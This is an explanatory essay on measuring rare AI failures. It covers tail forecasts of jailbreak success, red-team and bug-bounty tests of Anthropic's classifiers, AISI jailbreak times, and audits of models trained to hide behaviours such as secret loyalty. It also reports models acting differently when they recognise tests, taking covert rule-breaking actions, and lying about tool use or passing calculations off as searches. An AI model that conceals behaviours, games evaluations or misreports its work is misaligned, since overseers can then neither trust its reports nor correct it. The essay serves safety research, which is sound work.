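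At that point log S equals −log n, so −log n = aψ + b, and the forecast is

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print this equation with −b where it should have +b. This appears to be a slip, because it contradicts the line above it in their paper. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct form.

The score makes very small probabilities easier to compare. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% has a score of −1.5, and 50% has a score of 0.37. The score has no upper limit, so a line can continue upwards without predicting a probability above 100%.

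The expectation of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a given score falls in a nearly straight line once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues argue informally that language models should follow this pattern, but the main support is that the forecasts often work.

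Suppose a developer tests 999 inputs. The highest elicitation probability is 1.13% (a score of −1.5), and the tenth highest is 0.062% (a score of −2). The estimated shares of inputs with scores above these are 1/1,000 and 1/100, respectively. If the other eight scores lie on the line between these two, then a is −4.605 and b is −13.816, and each tenfold increase in the number of inputs adds 0.5 to the highest score.

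| Number of inputs | Score of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1 million | 0 | 37% |

With the wrong sign, the formula would give 99% for the riskiest of 1,000 inputs, although the developer has just measured 1.1%.

The riskiest input accounts for only part of the danger. If the line held for all 100,000 inputs and the model replied once to each, it would give about six harmful replies on average, most of them to the hundreds of inputs with a 0.1% to 7% chance of producing one. The original test would have had only about a 6% chance of showing a harmful reply if the developer had sampled one reply per input. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single prompt fails often.

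### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts designed to extract information about it. The researchers used small sets of these prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecast with its actual risk. The models under test were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them.

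When the researchers forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, down to 100 prompts, 72% were. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had larger errors on average.

For safety, the direction of an error matters as much as its size. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so this one is biased towards caution. Even so, a developer who relied on it would have underestimated the worst prompt about one time in three, and could not have known which forecasts were too low.

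The forecasts' average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least three and a half orders on average. Many of the probabilities were too small to matter, some as low as one in 10^40, and confusing 10^-40 with 10^-36 does no harm. But we can't tell from the average how many of the large misses were of that kind.

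The researchers also forecast the share of prompts with more than a given chance, such as 50%, of producing a forbidden keyword, in cases where too few test prompts had crossed that threshold to measure the share directly. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven. Forecasts from the bell curve were typically off by a factor of at least 2,000, because a small error in the height of the tail causes a large error in the estimated frequency.

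In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, without sampling any replies. This takes a single pass through the model but ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt and looked for a keyword anywhere in each reply. In some of these trials, no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50%, but a prompt in the larger set did. The forecast predicted this in 75% of those trials.

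In another experiment, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of instructions for jobs in areas such as sales or medicine, none of them written as attacks. The instructions were followed by multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, and about 24% were too low. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior in more open-ended situations.

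Jones and colleagues forecast only to query sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set, because they needed to measure the true values for comparison. Their suggestion that forecasting for billions of queries "only requires slightly more extrapolation" seems optimistic. Going from 1,000 test prompts to ten billion takes seven tenfold increases, and their experiments covered at most three. Such a forecast assumes that the line stays straight through the remaining increases, where nobody has any data.

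### When the test lacks a rare kind of input

Extrapolation also assumes that the riskiest inputs are more extreme versions of those in the test. Suppose that one input in 20,000 in the worked example is in a mixture of dialects that gets a harmful reply 90% of the time. A test of 999 inputs has a 95% chance of containing none of these, in which case the forecast for 100,000 inputs will still be 19%. But those 100,000 inputs will contain about five in the dialect mixture, each with a 90% chance of failure.

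Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically how such a gap adds to the forecast's error, and they separate it from two other sources of error. One is chance variation in the highest test scores, which tends to make the forecast slightly too high when the line uses ten of them. The other is curvature in the true tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low depending on which way the tail bends away from the line. A larger test reduces the risk of missing a rare kind of input but can't remove it, since there may always be a rarer kind.

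They found that forecasts can also be too low on real prompts. They took the prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each by how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest score for all eleven models tested, a group of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion. For the smallest Qwen3 model, one forecast was about one sixtieth of the true probability (1.8 orders of magnitude too low).

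An offensive first word is a crude measure of harm. The error also does not always go in this direction. Using a similar score on toxic prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts for the smallest Qwen3 model were too low on average when made from 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high from 5,000, and further above the true value from 25,000. They suggest that the score has a ceiling and that the line continues past it. A developer can't correct the forecasts by adding a fixed safety margin, because the size and direction of the error depend on the behaviour and the number of test prompts.

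### Training a model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast works, rather than improving the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split many inputs at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They fit the line to the small set, measure how far the highest scores in the large set lie from it, and adjust the model to reduce the squared errors.

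A model's failures can become easier to forecast because the model has become more likely to fail. In one trial run, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability on new inputs rose from about 11% to over 50%. To prevent this, the researchers' main method discards any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising an input's risk score.

The researchers tested it with a game in which users try to extract a secret password that the smallest Qwen3 model has been given and told never to reveal. They generated about 0.3% of the prompts with an algorithm that searches for effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. After training on 33 passwords, the squared forecast error for seven new passwords was about 60 times smaller, so a typical error was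 about eight times smaller. Ordinary training against leaks and correcting the original model's forecasts afterwards each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

Both kinds of training also cut the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. This makes the improvement in forecasts harder to interpret, because forecast errors tend to be smaller when training pushes all the scores down and closer together. When Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for this in a separate set of runs, the improvement from their main method disappeared. They still consider the improvement valid because the forecasts are more accurate, but it comes from a large change to the model.

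A gentler version of the training limits how far the scores can move. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, and most of this reduction remained after the adjustment. On WildChat, the forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of new prompts, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. Earlier WildChat runs with the main method also improved the forecasts, but Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those results as evidence for the method because the models they checked had stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks.

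They also trained a simple agent to reach a goal on a grid without stepping on traps. Their method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, and training the agent to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. When they added a correction to both agents' forecasts, the factors were 52 with their method and 26 with the performance training. So their method had no advantage by itself here, but it left errors that were easier to correct.

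Training on a risk score can also lower the score without making the model safer. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from a version with 4 billion parameters. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

The method's main weakness is its need for examples of the rare inputs. The large training sets included the attacks, which were usually missing from the small test sets. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the trained models on new passwords and new prompts, but only of the kinds included in training. A developer who doesn't know about a dangerous kind of prompt can't train a model to fail predictably on it. The largest model trained in the study had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method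 would work on the much larger models that most people use.

### Long tasks

None of the four studies validated its estimates or forecasts for agents working on long tasks or tested a leading model from 2026. Jones and colleagues used single replies and multiple-choice answers from 2024 Claude models. Angell and colleagues used single replies from five small open models that don't reason before they answer, and Nazeri and colleagues used short replies from models of a similar size. Schwarzer and Niekum mostly scored the first token of a reply, and their only multi-step task was the grid.

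Angell and colleagues explain how importance sampling could extend to a conversation by multiplying the weights of all the turns. In a long task, this product could vary enormously from one run to the next. Suppose the average squared weight is 1.5 for a single step and the steps are independent. Over 20 steps, the average square of the product is 1.5^20, or about 3,300, and the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to this figure. The 300 steps of the coding agent that deleted a database would require too many samples to be practical, unless the unsafe version differed from the real one at only a few steps.

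Extrapolation would avoid these weights, but it needs an elicitation probability for every test task. If each task takes an agent four hours, running 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 400,000 hours, or about 46 years, of agent time. A developer could run many copies at once, but would still need to grade 100,000 runs with a grader that can reliably find a single mistake in four hours of work.

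## Adversarial testing

Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. AI companies usually call it red teaming. A developer who can't do thousands of long runs can use it to look for the few that are most likely to go wrong.

If testers cause a failure even once, they disprove the claim that it can't happen, however strange the input, but not the claim that it happens only rarely. A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret, because its weight as evidence depends on how likely it was to expose a flawed system. Finding nothing doubles the odds that the system is safe if that chance was 50%, and multiplies them by 100 if it was 99%. Readers can't work out that chance from the result alone, because it depends on the testers' skill, how long they searched, what access they had and how many different approaches they tried.

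### Searching for failures of trained agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) measured how much better a directed search is than random testing at finding failures. They tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The testers could choose the starting condition (the shape of the track or the position of the joints) but not the chance events that followed.

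To direct the search, the researchers needed to predict which starting conditions were dangerous. The finished humanoid agent typically failed once in 110,000 complete runs, too rarely to learn from. But weaker versions of the same agent had failed much more often during training, so the researchers used records from that training to train a neural network that predicted the chance of failure from any starting condition. The search then drew many starting conditions at random, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

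| Episodes needed | Random testing | Directed testing |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| To find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| To estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. When calculated for each agent separately, the median reduction was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Finding a humanoid failure took an expected 77 hours of computing time at random and 76 minutes with the search. Most of the 76 minutes went on training the network.

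Finding no failures in a good directed search can be much stronger evidence than finding none in the same number of random tests. If a failure occurs once in 110,000 episodes, random testing needs about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it, which is more than the agent's entire training. If each episode of the directed search has a 1 in 33 chance of finding the failure, about 100 episodes give the same 95% chance. With 100 random episodes, the chance would be 0.1%.

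This advantage depends on the finished agent failing in ways similar to its weaker predecessors, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient otherwise. An agent with a new kind of weakness could pass the 100 directed episodes, and its result would look the same as a safe agent's.

### Success rates on chosen inputs

The humanoid agent failed about once in 33 episodes under the directed search and once in 110,000 in its normal environment. Using the first figure as the normal failure rate would overestimate it by a factor of more than 3,000. The search is supposed to produce many failures, so the rate it produces mostly measures how well the search works.

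Testers can estimate the real failure rate if they know how much more often they chose each input than it would normally occur. Uesato and colleagues did this by applying importance sampling to starting conditions instead of replies. They also showed that it is best to oversample each condition in proportion to the square root of its risk. A condition with 100 times the risk of another, equally common one should get only ten times as many tests, because the less risky conditions also contribute to the total failure rate.

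The table shows that this saves much less than the search for a single failure does. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 34 times fewer episodes than random testing, whereas finding a failure took 3,100 times fewer. The saving is smaller because the tester has to sample all the weak spots to estimate the rate, but needs only one to find a failure.

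Nobody knows how often a hand-written attack prompt would turn up in real use, so the success rate of such attacks can't be adjusted for that frequency. The rate therefore depends on who assembled the attacks and how. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports two such rates for Claude models with ordinary safety training and no further defences. In one test 86% of attacks succeeded, and in another about 14% did.

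Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of attacks, though the questions and the grading differed too. For the first test, the researchers threw out every prompt that failed even against a model without safety training. The second used a sample of what volunteers had tried in a competition, and they had often changed the question so much that a model without safety training gave a harmful enough answer only 16% of the time. Neither figure says how often the models helped anyone make a weapon. (How adversarial prompts compare with real traffic is a matter for the next section.)

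### Automated auditing

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used AI agents to search for failures, because agents can try far more approaches than a person. In an automated audit, an investigator agent questions another model and tries to work out what is wrong with it without knowing what to look for. Researchers test the investigator by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether the investigator finds it.

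In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for this purpose. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and denies it when asked directly. The researchers varied how they planted the behaviour and how they trained the model not to admit it. They then built an investigator agent and gave it different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under test, which fits Popper's view that varied tests are worth more than repeated ones.

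The investigator's success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the model. Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to catch than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and more thorough training against confession made models even harder to catch. The investigator therefore more often missed the models that were best trained to conceal the behaviour, which are the ones a developer should worry about most.

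Because of this, an average detection rate isn't enough to interpret a clean audit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator catches 70% of models with the easy kind of flaw and 20% of those with the hard kind. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that a model is clean by 3.3 if any flaw it has is the easy kind, but by only 1.25 if it is the hard kind. An auditor of a real model doesn't know which applies. A real flaw may also resemble neither kind, as Bertolino and Strigini warned about planted software faults.

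Searching over prompts also works badly when only a very specific context triggers the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to avoid that search by training the suspect model a little further on a small, fixed set of prompts and replies. In controlled experiments, this exposed hidden behaviours even though the auditors didn't know the trigger, and the training examples didn't have to resemble the behaviour closely. The researchers say the method still needs to be compared with other auditing methods. An auditor would also want to give a clean model the same training, since the training itself could have produced the behaviour.

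### Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers

The best-documented case of a failed search followed by a successful one is that of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These filter models screen users' prompts and the main model's replies, and block anything that seems to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field.

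Anthropic first tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It then invited the public to attack a version online from 3 to 10 February 2025. The figures below come from Sharma and colleagues and from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post accompanying their paper.

| | Bug bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | about 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
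| Estimated effort | over 3,000 hours in two months | about 3,700 hours in seven days |
| Forbidden questions | 10, on several kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | mostly one retry after each report | an automated grader |
| Largest prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | one, and one borderline case |

None of the 113 bounty reports showed a way to get all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. In the demonstration, nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and that another came close.

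The first result was correct but weaker than it sounded. The rule of three applies to hours as well as to replies. With no success in 3,000 hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate of discovery is 3/3,000, or one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, testers would have found 3.7 universal jailbreaks on average in the 3,700 hours of the demonstration, and they found one. If testers instead find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they have a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. The two results would therefore be compatible even if the systems and the groups of testers had been identical.

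The difference in results is harder to attribute to chance if all four people who cleared the eight levels count as successes. That is one success per 925 hours, and at that rate 3,000 hours would pass without a success only 4% of the time. The several differences between the tests would then have to account for most of the change.

The most important difference was probably the system being tested. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, and attacks are much easier to block if the system can also block that much ordinary traffic. Anthropic had since built an improved version for chemical weapons that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and the demonstration apparently used it. Participants in the demonstration also got faster feedback, from a grader that checked whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker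 would not have this help, and that in real use it could have spotted persistent attackers and updated the classifiers during the week.

The number of hours is uncertain because Sharma and colleagues estimated it from usage logs and self-reported hours, which participants may have exaggerated. Their central estimate for the bounty was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000" is a cautious summary. Using the central estimate would lower the bound to one per 1,570 hours.

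Even the count of zero involves a judgement. One report from the bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged the reply, so it did not count as a failure of the classifiers. That is fair for a claim about the classifiers alone, but the bounty did refute the broader claim that the system as deployed doesn't give out this information.

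The rule of three also assumes that every hour has the same chance of success, but the demonstration suggests otherwise. If participants spread their effort evenly over the week, a test that ended after five days would have recorded about 2,600 hours without a success. People learn from failed attempts, so their chance of success per hour may rise as they continue.

Once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, they can use it as often as they like and pass it on to people who could never have found it. A discovery rate of "one per 1,000 hours" therefore describes how much work the first success takes. It is very little guide to the harm that follows, which depends on how quickly the developer notices.

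### What effort measures

Anthropic later ran more tests and measured effort in queries. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare an earlier design with three newer ones by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The last column of the table adds the range of rates compatible with each count at 95% confidence, assuming that discoveries are independent.

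| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 10 to 32 |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 1 to 32 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 3 to 21 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.1 to 28 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final system is the most robust of the four. It had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, and testers took 30 hours to find the one they found, but the ranges overlap so much that the ranking could be due to chance. If the final system were as weak as the earlier design, there would still be a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, which gives a bound of at most about one per 580 hours.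 That result is weaker than the original bounty's because testers spent less time on the system, even though the system is probably better.

The third system in the table shows how much the results depend on who is searching. In 569,000 queries, no bounty participant found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The bounty result therefore applies only to people like those who took part. If an expert could do in one hour what participants did in 100, 3,000 participant hours without a success would be equivalent to 30 expert hours, and the upper bound on the success rate would be one per ten hours of expert work.

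The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests leading models, reports its results in expert hours. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. In one area, biological misuse, the time needed rose sharply between two leading systems released six months apart. Getting answers from the first took ten minutes with a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

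The most recent figure is for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, according to The Decoder and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Decoder also reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied.

Testers had got past the safeguards of every system AISI had tested by the time of its report, so the claim worth testing is that this takes an expert at least a certain number of hours. AISI's figures for single systems are weak evidence for that claim, because each is the time taken to reach one first success. If two systems were equally hard to break and success were equally likely in every hour, the second would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time, so the increase from ten minutes to seven hours is probably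 real. But it would take at least 1.4 times as long 42% of the time, so the difference between five hours and seven could easily be chance.

Strong protection in one area is also weak evidence of protection in others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that a jailbreak takes about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI found that safeguards had improved much less for some companies' systems and for models whose weights anyone can download, since users can easily train the refusals out of downloaded models or switch off their filters. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak either. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

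Testers with better access can also find more in an hour. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI provided prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model without some of its guardrails, the internal rules on what to block, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some defences so that the testers could attack the others separately. Few criminals would have any of this, so a successful attack may overstate how easy the system is to break from outside, but a failure despite this access would be much better evidence of safety than a failure by outsiders. Published results should therefore state the testers' access along with their hours. They should also state the tools, because an hour of typing prompts by hand covers much less than an hour with the software that The Star describes, which sent a model thousands of prompts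 automatically.

### Patching what testers find

A common objection to adversarial testing is that it leads developers to fix the specific examples it finds without fixing the underlying weakness. A model trained on the attacks that worked may learn only to recognise those attacks, in which case a slightly different one will still succeed.

Uesato and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. Besides using random testing and their own search, they replayed the starting conditions that had made each agent fail in training. For the median humanoid agent, this found a failure in about 10,000 episodes, roughly one-eleventh as many as random testing needed, and it took almost no work. For one of the five humanoid agents, it found no failures, because that agent had learned to handle every replayed condition, but other conditions could still make it fall. Replaying also found no failures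 in the driving agents, although all of those agents could still crash.

Replaying old attacks is worth doing because an update can bring back a weakness that an earlier one removed, but it can't show that the weakness is gone. OpenAI says that for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it reran the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The new rounds are more informative, though the company's own attackers may miss the same weaknesses that the company does.

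Another safeguard is for the developer to train on half of the successful attacks and reserve the other half for testing. Suppose every attack worked before the patch, and afterwards 1% of the first half and 60% of the second still do. The patch has then mostly taught the model to recognise the training examples. If instead only 2% of the second half still work, the patch has probably removed a more general weakness. Dividing the attacks by tester is better than dividing them by prompt, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. Cunningham and colleagues did this, evaluating classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work had never gone into the training data. However, they also used these exchanges to choose each classifier's weight in a combined system, which will have inflated that system's measured performance. Equal weights did nearly as well, so the effect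 was probably small.

A more serious limitation of held-out attacks is that they are fixed in advance and can't be adapted to the defence. Sharma and colleagues tested their improved classifiers on attacks built from techniques and transformations they had left out when augmenting the training data. The protected system refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Within days of the announcement, members of the public had found a universal jailbreak in the demonstration. They could see what the classifiers blocked and change their approach.

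Fresh testers can adapt, and they haven't spent months looking at the system the way its developers have. They are most useful after a fix. After further testing exposed weaknesses in the earlier classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the design was at fault, because one classifier saw only the prompt and the other only the reply. They replaced these with a single classifier that reads both together, then asked testers to attack the new system from scratch. The testers found one universal jailbreak, after 100 hours, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four they had found in the earlier design.

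OpenAI made several updates to GPT-5.5 after AISI broke its safeguards, but according to The Decoder, AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six hours therefore apply to the earlier version and do not count as testing of the final one. The updates may have made the system much harder to break, or they may have blocked one jailbreak and left similar ones open.

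## Tests that models recognise, and tests on real conversations

A test that finds no failures is evidence about real use only if the model would behave the same way there. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently.

Suppose a model fails once in 100 real uses but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 99% of tests, only about 10 of 1,000 tests can produce a failure, and the model has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000. If it recognised none of them, the chance would be 0.004%. In general, if a share u of the tests is unrecognised, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure rises from 3/n to 3/(un). The same correction applies when a grader catches only a share of the failures.

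That is the worst case. A model that can recognise a test may not think about being tested, and even if it does, it may behave the same way. Researchers can measure fairly directly whether a model can recognise tests, but it is much harder to establish how this ability affects its behaviour.

### Recognising a test

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) built the first dedicated benchmark of whether models can tell tests from real use, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. As Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) explain in *EvalDetectBench*, Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The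 best overall score was 0.83, and the best score on transcripts of agents was 0.95.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 transcripts and 12 models, including several newer ones. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The rise from 0.83 to 0.89 doesn't show progress since 2025, because the transcripts and questions were different, and both affect scores. Asking every model the same fixed questions lowered some scores by up to 0.08. All the models tended to rate conversations with Claude models as more like real use than conversations with other models, so a benchmark's result depends partly on which models' conversations it contains.

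These studies measure what a model can do when somebody asks it directly. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what the model would notice unprompted, but this assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

### Saying so

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes they mention there that they may be in a test. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, measured this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). A second model read the reasoning and judged whether the first had explicitly concluded that it was being evaluated. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the frequency of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

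A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal activity of six open models when each was told it was talking to a real user and when it was told it was talking to an AI evaluator. The difference gave them a direction in each model's activity, which they used to score other prompts. At the best layer of every model, the score separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet a grader found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies to the benchmark, and the score barely predicted which replies would show awareness. The score may partly reflect the wording of benchmark questions, so it doesn't prove that the models had concluded they were being tested.

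Developers have started to monitor these remarks anyway. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam mentions a test in evaluations and in real traffic, and warns that a low rate doesn't show a lack of awareness. A high rate is more informative. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model talked about being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

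### Acting on it

OpenAI and Apollo Research found causal evidence that models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, less often when they were aware of being tested and more often when they were unaware. The researchers had trained the models to avoid covert actions, and could not rule out that part of the resulting drop came from the models noticing the tests.

Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more.

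In experiments of this kind, suppressing awareness may also suppress something else that keeps the model safe. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified neurons that were unusually active or inactive when a model wrote that it was in a test. Holding those neurons at their normal level almost eliminated the remarks. In one model, it also reduced refusals, even in replies where the model would not have mentioned a test. The missing remarks explained only a small part of this drop, and about half of it came from the neurons' direct effect on refusal. So a model that becomes less cautious after such an intervention hasn't necessarily been pretending during tests.

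The kind of test a model suspects also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the open model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that a user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. Much of this gap probably reflects the requests themselves, since a dangerous request is more likely to look like a test of boundaries. When the researchers had the model continue from reasoning that kept such a sentence and from reasoning cut off before it, the difference was small. Among continuations that didn't mention testing again, keeping a sentence about boundaries raised refusals by 3.9 percentage points, and keeping one about ability made no clear difference.

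Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Sometimes recognition doesn't make a test less representative of real use. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that some tasks are so dramatic that a model would suspect a test even if a real user set them. If these tasks occur equally often in testing and in use, the suspicion affects both and the test still represents use. A clue that exists only in the test environment, such as an obviously fake company name, can make the test less representative because it raises suspicion only there.

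### Replaying real conversations

One way to remove such clues is to start from conversations that really took place. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which earlier sections described briefly, works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, with identifying information removed.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply.
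3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a grader model check every reply for each known kind of failure. The share of replies that fail is the forecast for real use.
5. Fix the forecasts and the grader's instructions.
6. Release the model, run the same grader on its real conversations, and compare.

The new model replies only once in each conversation. It sees the user's real messages, but the user never reacts to what it writes.

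Williams and colleagues tested the method on the "Thinking" versions of four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They analysed about 1.3 million real conversations and tracked 20 categories of failure, including hateful content, help with violence, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. For the earlier models, they reconstructed what the method would have predicted.

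The researchers compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One assumes that every failure will be as common in the new model as in the previous one. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI says in GPT-5.4's system card, its published report on the model's tests, that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic, so the researchers used past releases to convert those error rates into forecasts of real rates. Challenging prompts were available for only nine of the 20 categories, and all nine were types of disallowed content.

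### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Here are six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
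| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation very accurately forecast a threefold increase in lying about tools, which an assumption of no change would have missed. But for calculator hacking (passing off a calculation as a web search), it did worse than assuming no change. It predicted that the behaviour would nearly disappear, but the behaviour became three times as common. Overall, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low and seven were too high. The median error across all the releases was a modest factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI, though the largest errors were more than ten times that.

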